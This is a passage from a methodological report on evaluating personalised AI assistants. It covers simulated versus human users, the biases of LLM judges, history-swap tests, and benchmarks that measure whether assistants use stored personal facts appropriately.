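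The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those that GPT-4o had never completed in five simulated runs to those it had always completed. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded in 45.2% of trials, about 5 points below the simulated average, which is 50% by design. The average error at each level was 15.1 points, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall figure. With people playing the customer, the success rate was 30.8% at the hardest level, where simulated success was zero, but only 39.0% at the level where simulated success was 60%. The gap at the hardest level is partly a selection effect, since a task that has failed five times in a row will often succeed on another attempt, whoever plays the customer. Selection cannot explain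 the gap at the 60% level.

The errors were also larger for some groups. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of trials with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among speakers over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. With young participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria, the assistant succeeded in 43.5% to 46.2% of trials, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

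Reading simulated transcripts can also mislead a team about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of those with people, which usually failed because of something the user did or misunderstood. A team that reads only simulated failures will see too few of these misunderstandings, which a better assistant might have noticed and cleared up.

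### Simulated users that break their instructions

A simulated user can fail in a more basic way, by departing from its assigned role. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) audited seven simulators for this on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. GPT-5.5 was always the assistant, and its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions.

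To find these breaches, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write four to eight criteria for each task. Each criterion had to quote the instruction it was based on, concern only the user, and be possible to disprove from a transcript. A second model reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the transcripts without knowing which simulator had produced them. A run counted as faithful only if it met every criterion.

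The simulated users' most common fault, with 480 cases, was giving information before the assistant asked for it. One simulated customer opened with a name and phone number that the assistant was supposed to request. Giving information early lowered the assistant's success rate by only about 4 points on average, so the fault would be hard to detect from success rates alone. Simulated users abandoned or changed their goal less often, in 134 cases, but the assistant's success rate was about 52 points lower when they did. Two simulators can also produce the same score even if one follows its instructions much less often. On the telecoms tasks, the assistant succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the simulated user, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to its instructions in only 47.4% of runs, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

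Early disclosure by a simulated user does more damage in a test of personalisation or proactive help, because it reveals the hidden goal, just as a careless opening request would. The test then can't detect whether an assistant has become better at asking questions.

Faithful simulators need not be expensive. Gemma-31B, an open model, kept to its instructions in 84.5% of runs at less than 2 cents a run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77.8% at 18 cents. But the audit misses some failures. In the telecoms tasks, where the user also has to change settings on a phone, a code check found 54 runs in which the simulated user had skipped a required action, and 23 of them had passed every criterion in the audit.

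Jain and Sandhu stress that adherence is also different from realism. Real customers misread instructions and leave things out, so a simulated user that never does is less realistic in that respect. Adherence still matters because, without it, nobody knows which task the assistant was given.

### Customers who were free to say no

The people in the τ-bench studies pursued goals they had been assigned, but real users can lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an AI sales assistant and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a match for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations.

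Chen took 374 of these conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and had a model write the customer's next message from the customer's profile and the conversation so far. A language model then rated both this message and the real one from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). For customers who later paid, the simulated messages scored on average only 0.09 points higher than the real ones. For those who did not, the gap was 0.40 points. For example, one parent wrote "Busy", but the simulated parent asked, "How much?" In this group, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones.

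When Chen's prompt said the simulator could be bored, curt or impatient, the average error almost disappeared, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed. The simulator was 0.10 too keen for customers who did not pay and 0.19 too reluctant for those who did. Even a perfect simulator would seem a little too keen in the first group and too reluctant in the second, because it is given only the conversation so far, while the customer's real next message often hints at whether they will pay later. Chen's conclusion that prompting cannot solve the problem is therefore too strong.

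There is firmer evidence that simulated users without such an instruction are too interested on average, especially under pressure. After a sales pitch, a model labelled 75.2% of simulated messages as being about considering a purchase, compared with 45.3% of real ones. The data come from a single service, and no human checked the labels. But the result suggests a risk for any test of proactive help, because a simulated user who never loses patience will not penalise an assistant that asks too many questions or pushes unwanted suggestions.

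### What simulation can support

Simulated users remain useful for comparing assistants. Dou and colleagues collected ratings from 107 people who had worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents. They then had GPT-4o play the same users, and a language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. Across 27 combinations of assistant and type of task, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents, where 1 would mean the same order. Without a profile of each user's knowledge, preferences and style, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human ratings. However, the researchers drew the profiles from the same conversations that the simulator was replaying, which a team cannot do for users it has never met. A simulator may also put the assistants in the right order while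 making them all look too good.

Individual users are harder to simulate. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four models, some of them tailored to preferences the same people had given two years earlier. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the models, but its individual judgements agreed with people's far less often than people agreed with themselves. It also raised a narrower range of topics than people did, and the position of an answer on the screen influenced it more. So simulated users can help show which assistant most people prefer, but they are weak evidence that an assistant suited a particular person, which is what an evaluation of personalisation needs to measure.

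Inflated scores matter less when a developer is comparing two versions of an assistant and the inflation is the same for both. If a simulator adds 10 points to each version's score, the difference between them doesn't change. The comparison becomes unreliable when the versions differ in something the simulator distorts, such as how many questions they ask. Success in simulation also matters in itself when developers train assistants against simulated users, which a later section discusses.

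### A procedure for using simulated users

Evaluators should start with at least three simulators from different model families and avoid using the model under test as one of them. They should keep the simulators' versions and prompts fixed while comparing assistants. If a simulator has to change, they should rerun the old assistant with the new simulator.

The next step is to audit each simulator against the scenarios. For Ruth, the criteria might be that she does not mention her father's ticket until the assistant asks, does not approve a hotel with steps at the door, invents no facts, and does not end the conversation while something is still unbooked. Code can check some of this, and a person should read a sample of the transcripts. If a simulator breaks these criteria often, evaluators should repair it and rerun every trial. Deleting only the faulty trials would bias the comparison if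 one version of the assistant causes more of them.

The audit also needs testing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one assistant. Checks from three earlier projects caught five or six of them, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had designed these checks after seeing what the others missed. A team can run a small version of this test by telling a simulated Ruth to accept any hotel and seeing whether the audit detects the fault.

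The team should then have people play the same users in a smaller set of scenarios that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks. These people should vary in age and dialect as the real users do, and they should use both versions of the assistant without knowing which is which. The team should compare success rates for simulated users and people at each level of difficulty, because the simulator's errors can cancel out in the average. If the team uses these conversations to improve a simulator, it needs new ones, with different people and tasks, to check the improvement.

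Evaluators should report each simulator's results separately, next to the results for people. The figures below are invented, and every row covers the same scenarios.

| Who plays the users | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Simulator B | 64% | 73% | 9 points |
| Simulator C | 75% | 76% | 1 point |
| People | 55% | 62% | 7 points |

All three simulators overstate how often the assistant succeeds, but A and B show about the same gain as people do, while C shows almost none. If C's transcripts show that it gives all its information in the first message, and the new version improves mainly by asking better questions, that would explain the missing gain. Averaging the three simulators would give a gain of 6 points, close to the human figure, and would hide C's different result.

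## Separating personalisation from general answer quality

Suppose a new version of the assistant reads hotel reviews more carefully than the old one and avoids any hotel that guests call noisy. It will book Ruth a quiet room more often, so its score on her soft preference will rise even if it never opens the chat in which she complained about the bar. This improvement helps every user and doesn't depend on any information about her. To test whether its memory system works, a team needs a measure that this kind of improvement doesn't change.

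LLM judges add to the problem because they tend to rate good writing as personalised. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) showed this with 100 ordinary prompts. Two Qwen models, one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 0.8 billion, answered the prompts without any information about a user. The larger model also answered with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, still without any information. A judge model then rated the answers for general quality and personalisation. It rated personalisation with no user described, with a random list of style traits, or with an invented persona.

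| Who answered | General quality | Personalisation, no user described | Fit to style traits | Fit to a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.8B model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| 27B model pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |

The smaller model's personalisation scores were 16% to 30% lower than the larger one's, although neither model had any information about the user. Pretending to know the user more than doubled the persona-fit score, from 0.81 to 1.78, while general quality fell. Spohn and colleagues describe a scale of 1 to 10, which cannot produce averages below 1, so the persona scores are safer to compare with each other than to read as absolute grades.

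### Preferences that nobody can guess

The remedy that Spohn and colleagues propose, Arbitrary Preference Mapping or APM, makes users' preferences random, so that neither good writing nor a stereotype earns credit on average. One run goes like this:

1. Each simulated user has an attribute vector *a*, a list of ten numbers for traits of the user's own writing, such as enthusiastic, verbose or anxious. A trait counts +1 if the user shows it, −1 if the user shows its opposite and 0 otherwise. In the standard setting, only one number differs from zero.
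2. A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in that user's style, and these prompts become the user's history.
3. A random table of numbers, *C*, turns the traits into preferences about answers: *p* = *Ca*. There are ten possible preferences, such as persuasive, casual or gentle. Enthusiastic users may like persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next. The assistant never sees *C*.
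4. The assistant answers a new prompt, and a judge rates how strongly the answer *y* shows each of the ten qualities. Nobody asks the judge whether the answer is good or suits the user.
5. The reward adds up these ratings, *J*, weighted by the user's preferences: *r* = Σⱼ pⱼ Jⱼ(y).

An unpersonalised assistant scores zero on average. Since pⱼ is a sum, the reward equals Σⱼ Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ aᵢ Jⱼ(y). The evaluator draws *C* independently of the users and prompts, and an assistant that has no information about the user cannot adapt its answer to *C*. The average of each term is therefore the average of Cⱼᵢ multiplied by the average of aᵢ Jⱼ(y). Positive and negative signs are equally likely in *C*, so the average of Cⱼᵢ is zero, and so is the average reward.

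For example, suppose the judge overrates persuasiveness and gives a generic answer 9 for it. The reward is 9 in a run where enthusiastic users like persuasion and −9 in a run where they dislike it, so the inflated score cancels out and the average reward is 0. An assistant that has learned what users want in each run might score 8 for persuasiveness in the first and 3 in the second, which gives rewards of 8 and −3 and an average of 2.5. Inflated scores cancel only on average, which is why Spohn and colleagues used ten different mappings.

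The assistants had to learn each mapping from 4,000 training users, who scored sample answers, and were then tested on 1,000 new users. The best method, routing, trains a small classifier to predict a user's strongest preference from their prompts, then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the assistant's prompt. Its win-to-loss ratio against unpersonalised answers, counted across users, was 1.79 with the 27B model and 1.40 with Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods that looked up similar users reached 1.17 and 1.16 with the larger model and made no difference with the smaller one. When the researchers gave the 27B model each user's true strongest preference, the ratio was 2.88, so the classifier was missing much of what there was to learn. Giving the classifier four prompts per user instead of the usual two raised routing's ratio to 2.21.

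The main limit of APM is that it uses arbitrary preferences instead of real ones. People who write tersely may well want short answers, and an assistant that acts on this hint would serve them better but get no credit for it here. The test also covers only ten qualities of style and leaves out facts and plans. The proof applies equally to an assistant that reads the history but has had no feedback, because it can notice a user's enthusiasm without knowing what enthusiastic users want in this run. APM can therefore compare methods that learn from feedback, but it cannot grade a finished assistant such as Ruth's.

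Still, any team can balance the preferences of the users in its test suite. If as many users want long answers as want short ones, a judge that favours long answers cannot raise the average score of an assistant that treats all users alike.

### The history-swap test

A simpler test works with any assistant that reads a user's history. The evaluator runs each scenario with the user's own history, with another user's history and with no history, then grades all three results against the original user's goals. The figures below are invented.

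| Version | Own history | Another user's history | No history | Personalisation effect (own minus another's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 58 | 57 | 4 |
| B | 70 | 67 | 66 | 3 |

Version B is 8 points better with the user's own history and 9 points better with no history at all. Its personalisation effect fell from 4 points to 3, a difference that could easily be chance. These results suggest that B gives better answers in general, with no sign that it makes better use of what it knows about people. A team that tested only with the user's own history might credit the 8-point gain to its new memory system.

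*APeB* (2026), a benchmark for language model agents, includes a test that swaps the user's history for someone else's. In 500 sampled sessions, agents received the same request and candidates with no history, the user's own history, or another person's history of the same length. Useful performance depended on having the user's own history, and the other person's history did not substitute for it.

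The size of the effect depends heavily on who the other user is. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a small model sort news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the user's history, then tried several replacements for those six articles.

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A mixture of other users' articles, in the same categories as the user's own | 78.4% |
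| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Swapping in a random user's history lowered the score by 10.1 points, but this overstates how much the model gained from personalisation. The user's own history raised the score by only 2.3 points compared with a model trained to work without one. The rest of the gap arose because the wrong history misled the model. Much of the effect also came from subject matter. When the researchers replaced the articles with their six category labels, the gap between the user's own list and a stranger's was still 86% as large. The user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for people whose data the model had seen in training, but by 0.65 points for new users, too little to distinguish from zero. This is one old task with short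 histories, so the numbers will not transfer to other assistants, but the same confusions can arise in any test that swaps histories.

Swapping Ruth's history for a random stranger's would put her on the wrong train, because the assistant would be using the wrong calendar. The score would drop sharply, but that would be poor evidence that the assistant understands her taste in hotels. Her twin's history is a better replacement because only the choice of street should change. The random swap is still worth running to check that the assistant uses the history at all. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a similar range of replacements, from single records with matching content to whole profiles.

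An assistant can also benefit from a person's history without learning much about their taste. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, had language models predict how 200 shoppers would rate coats, from 1 to 5, given 24 of each person's earlier ratings. Gupta then shuffled each person's ratings among the same coats, which preserved how harshly they rated but removed the record of which coats they liked. A small Qwen model was off by an average of 1.69 points with no history, 1.07 with the true history and 1.22 with the shuffled one. About three quarters of the improvement remained after the shuffle, so it came from learning how high the person's ratings usually are. That is useful, but a team that compared only "history" with "no history" would have mistaken it for knowledge of the person's taste.

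### Real chats and human raters

A swap test is limited by how well the grader can recognise what suits a user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, examined this using 550 real conversations from 50 users. They had people judge the results of three stages of personalisation: extracting facts about the user from past chats, choosing the facts that matter for a new request, and writing an answer that uses them.

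In the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B read the chats and listed lasting attributes of each user, such as being a Java developer. Three annotators checked 1,983 attributes, drawn from 47 real users and from 30 invented users in three synthetic benchmarks. Compared with the synthetic chats, they judged an additional 22% of the attributes from real chats to be doubtful or wrong, so synthetic chats make this stage look easier than it is.

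In 53.9% of the problem attributes, the model generalised too far, as when it concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 20.3% lacked evidence. In 16.1%, the model confused the task with the person, as when it credited a user with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter. To repair these errors, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' verdicts and sent the attributes it flagged back to the model for revision. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

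For the second stage, the researchers paired the real users' attributes with 41 new prompts and asked whether each attribute should affect the answer. The annotators marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. Using irrelevant information is a separate fault, which the next section covers.

Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.597 among the LLM judges, 0.426 among the human annotators, and 0.300 between the two groups. A team that checks its LLM judge against other LLM judges may therefore find a consensus that people don't share.

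In the third stage, the five models answered each prompt twice, once generically and once with the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators saw both answers in random order and rated which they preferred in light of each attribute. On the resulting scale, 1 strongly favours the generic answer, 3 is neutral and 5 strongly favours the personalised one. They rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The average was 3.18, a small gain given that people had already picked out the relevant attributes. The models also rated the answers.

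| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

All five judges rated the personalised answers too highly. The judge with the best correlation, about 0.37, also inflated its ratings the most, so a team has to check both how a judge ranks answers and its average rating. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges cannot replace people here. That is right but incomplete, because the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so much of the difficulty lies in the task itself. The annotators were guessing what would suit a stranger, and the users never saw the answers.

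Some of the disagreement comes from how raters treat answers that openly mention the user's attributes, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Several of the open models rated these answers higher. The mentions barely affected the annotators' ratings (0.03 points), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated answers containing them 0.39 points lower. A new version of an assistant that only mentions more facts about the user could therefore score higher with one judge and lower with another.

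### Getting better verdicts from an LLM judge

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges on cases with a known right answer. Each of its 403 scenarios has a conversation history, a request, a correct response and a response with one deliberate error. In some scenarios, the error is ignoring a preference that the response should have followed. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two people recognised 94.4% of these errors, and the best reported judge, Kimi K2.5, recognised 63.9%. Across the whole benchmark, the judges mistook 26.6% of these errors for the opposite one, in which a response uses information it should have ignored. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly.

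Asking judges to choose between two responses helped much more. They chose the correct response over the faulty one 89.0% of the time when they saw the two side by side. When they scored one response at a time, they gave the correct one a higher score in only 63.0% of pairs, and most of the other pairs were ties.

This result does not justify asking a judge whether the old or new version's answer is more personal, because Liu and colleagues had matched their pairs for accuracy, detail and style. Two versions of an assistant may differ in all three, and general quality would then sway the judge again. A better design combines the side-by-side comparison with the history swap. The judge sees Ruth's criteria and two answers from the same version, one based on her history and one on her twin's, and picks the one that suits her better. The same model wrote both, so their general quality should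 be about equal. The team then compares how often each version's answer based on the user's own history wins.

Even a judge that passes these tests may not predict what users will say about their own results. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers while they used a tool that writes personalised reports on scientific literature. Four LLM judges then predicted which of the tool's outputs each person had disliked, but none did significantly better than always guessing "liked". The judges had six worked examples and the same context as the users, though more elaborate prompts or training might improve them. Until a team can compare a judge's verdicts on "fits this user" with ratings from its own users, it should treat those verdicts as provisional and prefer criteria that can be checked with code or a narrow question.

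### Floors and ceilings

Personalisation scores are hard to interpret without reference points, such as a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of an answer that cannot be personal, and the ceiling is the score of an answer that is as personal as possible.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used a floor and a ceiling to test whether language models can imitate the style of 50 bloggers. It measured similarity mainly with LUAR, a model trained to recognise whether texts share an author. Posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, the ceiling, and posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626, the floor. A Qwen model wrote posts in four ways, one of them without any information about the blogger, and scored between 0.484 and 0.508. All four scores were below the floor, so the generated posts resembled the target blogger's writing less than a random other blogger's posts did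 on average. Without these reference points, a developer might report only that five sample posts had raised the score from 0.484 to 0.508.

One explanation is that LUAR simply detects machine writing. Sawant argues against this in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), because LUAR could still tell apart generated posts aimed at different bloggers. But each post was generated from a summary of a real post by its target blogger, so differences in subject matter may explain some of this. A floor based on human writing is also hard for a machine to reach. The same model writing without information about the author is a more useful floor for tracking gains, and it scored 0.484. The best method scored 0.024 higher, little more than the margin of error on each score.

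Reference points can also expose a faulty metric. In a second test, an LLM judge listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked a text for them. When a model described the blogger's style in a profile and then wrote posts from it, those posts showed 54.2% of the traits, compared with 42.7% for the bloggers' own posts. The bloggers' own posts should have scored highest, so the judge was evidently rewarding text written to a checklist like its own. The floor also revealed a different fault. When the writing prompts quoted the opening of the real post, the judge classed 50% of the unpersonalised texts as something the blogger could have written, compared with 22% when the prompts were neutral summaries.

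For an assistant, the wrong-history run can serve as the floor, and a run with the user's true goals in the prompt as the ceiling. Suppose versions A and B from the swap test score 78 and 85 when given those goals. A then gains 4 of a possible 20 points (78 minus 58) from the user's history, or 20%, and B gains 3 of a possible 18 (85 minus 67), or 17%. Both versions could serve users much better if they knew what users wanted, so the team should work on how they find and select information. In VitaBench 2.0, by contrast, the models' weak point was acting on preferences they already had.

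### Differences between users

A model's average score can rise while its answers get worse for some users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It ranked the models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the one from all users' votes. With the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates how likely each model is to win, the average rank correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo ratings, the system used in chess, the average was 0.43.

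Individual rankings clearly diverge from the aggregate, but these figures probably exaggerate how much users' tastes differ. The least active users cast only 25 votes across 20 models, so a model's place in one of their rankings might rest on two or three comparisons. Even users with identical tastes would get different rankings from so few votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry gives the lower correlation because it is more sensitive to individual preferences. It is also more sensitive to noise, since a model that has won its only comparison gets an extreme rating.

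A user's needs can reverse a ranking even when the test problems stay the same. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges compare solutions to programming problems from the point of view of different kinds of user. GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons for a beginner and 91% for an advanced programmer. When the researchers also rewrote the problems as each user might have phrased them, the figures became 77% and 58%. Rewording the problems without personalising them hardly changed the original result. The percentages show how much a single overall ranking can depend on the assumed user, but not what real beginners prefer, because the users were invented and the judges were models.

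Teams should therefore look at how many users gain and how many lose, but treat each person's results with some caution. In the news task, most of the apparent differences between users were noise, because each person had only about five test items. Romanova and colleagues found that a tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total effect of the history swap, but the spread was almost as uneven when they reshuffled the results to simulate users who all had the same underlying effect. Unless a team has many scenarios for each user, it is safer to compare groups defined in advance, such as beginners and experts.

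### Which metric to use

| What the team wants to know | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant meet this user's goals? | Score on the scenario's criteria, with the user's own history | Rises with general quality |
| Does it use the history at all? | Own history against a random user's | A misleading history exaggerates the effect |
| Does it use this person's preferences? | Own history against a twin's, judged side by side | Someone has to write the twins |
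| Which method learns style best from feedback? | APM | Preferences are arbitrary, and each mapping needs its own training |
| How much could better memory add? | Position between the wrong-history floor and the true-goals ceiling | Depends on a complete list of goals |
| Who gains and who loses? | Results by user or by group | Very noisy with few scenarios per user |

For routine comparisons between versions, the criteria score and the twin swap are enough, and they need only two runs of each scenario. The criteria score shows whether users are better served, and the swap shows whether personalisation is the reason. A run without any history takes little extra work and also shows how the assistant will treat a new user. The true-goals run is worth doing when the swap shows little effect and the team has to decide whether to improve the memory system or the model that uses it.

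## Testing when personal information should and should not be used

A history swap can show that an assistant uses what it knows about Ruth, but not whether it should. Her history improves the answer about Edinburgh, but if a suite contains only requests like that one, an assistant that mentions her father in every answer loses no points. It may even score higher, because using every stored fact is the surest way to include the relevant one. The suite would not detect that the assistant also mentions her father when she asks how to transpose a song for clarinet.

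### Balanced test sets

Anthropic faced the same problem when it tested web search in its Claude app. The team wrote tests for both questions that call for a search, such as what the weather is, and questions the model can answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests, and the team still adds examples as new problems appear.

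A balanced test set includes some requests that need a stored fact about the user and others that the assistant should answer without it. The fact is easiest to ignore when the question is unrelated to it, and harder to ignore when the topic matches and only the circumstances make the fact irrelevant. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs that test this harder case. Each pair presents the same stored preference and the same request in two different circumstances, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them.

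In one pair of situations, the user's stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, and the user wants advice on what to buy at a market counter. When the user had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended the hand-poured coffee. When the user could afford only coffee from the self-serve urn, the model advised skipping it and visiting another shop later.

Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered both halves appropriately in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. They used the preference in both halves in 71% to 92% of pairs. These figures exclude answers that hedged by giving one suggestion for each situation, which a real user might find helpful. The labels are also open to dispute, since somebody that particular about coffee might well prefer to wait. But a few doubtful labels cannot explain why the models used the preference so often.

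A pair for Ruth could use the request "Can you find a hotel in Glasgow for Saturday night?" In one version, she has just said that she has an early rehearsal on Sunday. In the other, she is booking for a friend who wants to be near the clubs. Her dislike of noise should affect only the first answer. The set should test the same fact both where it should be used and where it should not, because otherwise an assistant could pass by learning which kinds of fact to use, without considering the request.

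### Missing, ignored or misplaced information

When an assistant handles personal information badly, the fault may lie in the memory system or in the model that reads its output. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) gives an invented example of a retrieval failure. A user who needs a wheelchair asks the assistant to book a hotel but doesn't mention the wheelchair. The memory system has a record of it but looks only for memories that resemble the request, so the assistant books a hotel the user cannot use.

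In other cases, the model has the fact in its context but does not use it. Chen and Paracha measured this with PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user states a preference and later makes a request that it should affect. They used 1,000 items, with ten turns of filler conversation between the preference and the request. The small, older model gpt-4o-mini had the whole conversation in its context, so it did not need to retrieve the preference. It followed the preference in 3.3% of items, compared with 1.4% when it had no memory. In 65.4% of items, it went against the preference without showing any awareness of it.

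Chen and Paracha also tested their own memory system, Leto, which puts a short profile of the user into every conversation, and it scored 60.5%. The preference appeared in the context in 84% of items, and the assistant followed it in 64% of those. For six other memory systems, the preference appeared in 12% to 69% of items, and the assistant followed it in 32% to 56% of those. These shares are approximate because they counted a preference as present if the context contained at least 40% of its main words.

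The 3.3% figure comes from one weak model and is little evidence of how current assistants perform. But *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that newer models, including the GPT-5 series, also follow preferences less well as the context grows.

Older memory benchmarks mostly test retrieval. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them and found that 47.4% to 66.1% of all answers were wrong and the necessary evidence was missing from the context, while only 5.8% to 13.7% were wrong even though the evidence was there. A higher score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect only better retrieval.

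The third failure is using information where it does not belong. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest in facial surgery, and car-buying advice that turns into a lecture about preparing for a presentation. Better retrieval can make this failure more common because it gives the model more facts to misuse.

To tell these failures apart, evaluators need to record what the memory system put into the model's context in each trial. If the assistant booked the wrong hotel, they cannot tell from its answer alone whether it ignored the fact about the wheelchair or never saw it.

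### How much a fact should count

Sometimes personal information should influence the answer without determining it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that labels each combination of preference and request "ignore", "support" or "dominate". "Ignore" means that the preference should not affect the answer, "support" means that personal suggestions belong alongside general ones, and "dominate" means that the preference should determine the answer. Comparing the label with how the assistant used the preference identifies any error.

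| What the assistant did | Label: ignore | Label: support | Label: dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the preference | Correct | Under-personalisation | Under-personalisation |
| Mixed personal and general suggestions | Redundant information | Correct | Redundant information |
| Let the preference dominate | Filter bubble | Filter bubble | Correct |

For instance, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. An assistant that recommends fast tracks has followed a preference it should have ignored.

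People whom Feng and colleagues asked to choose the labels got 86% of the "ignore" cases right. Four models from 2024 and 2025 got 6% to 38% right, even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied. GPT-5 recognised 82% of the "dominate" cases but only 12% of the "ignore" cases. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results for single preferences do not support this, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score.

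Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, grade every stored fact separately. Each fact has a target level of 0 (ignore), 1 (limited support) or 2 (control over a main conclusion), and an LLM judge decides which level the answer actually gave it. The over-use total O adds up how far facts exceeded their targets, and the under-use total U adds up how far they fell short. The two severity scores for a response are

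over-use = 1 − 0.5^O and under-use = 1 − 0.5^U.

Suppose her father's trouble with stairs should control the choice of hotel for Ruth's trip to Edinburgh, her dislike of noise should have limited influence, and the York hostel should have none. The assistant finds a step-free hotel but ignores the noise and bases the price on the York trip. U is 1 and O is 2, so the under-use severity is 0.5 and the over-use severity is 0.75. A combined score, 0.5^(O+U), is 0.125 out of a perfect 1.

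The benchmark has 1,500 test examples covering health, coding and general assistance. The table shows how often three of the nine models tested made each of the two errors, which can both occur in the same response.

| Model | Responses with over-use | Responses with under-use | Every fact at the right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.3% | 35.8% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.2% | 31.1% | 12.2% |
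| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 61.6% | 15.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall, and Qwen3-8B was the only model that under-used facts more often than it over-used them. Cao and colleagues also trained three models to use memory better. Their own method reduced both errors on all three, but every standard method they tried reduced one error and increased the other on at least one model. Developers should therefore expect to trade one error against the other whenever they tune a memory system. The grading seems sound, since a human annotator agreed with the judge on 96.7% of 150 sampled decisions.

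### What memory and profiles cost

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions for 20 users to detect irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement, and repetition, where an assistant gives nearly the same answer to different questions. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Adding memory to a model lowered its scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The researchers also tested the memory systems on LoCoMo, an older benchmark of recall from long conversations. The table below shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with higher scores better in both columns.

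| Memory system | Avoiding over-use (OP-Bench) | Recall (LoCoMo) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | Not reported |
| Plain search over past conversations | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 77.9 |

MemOS recalled far more than plain search did, but it also over-used more of what it recalled. Mem0 recalled less than plain search and still over-used more of it, so over-use is not just a side effect of good recall. Filters that screened or condensed the retrieved memories raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but the most effective filters often reduced recall, by up to 8.5%.

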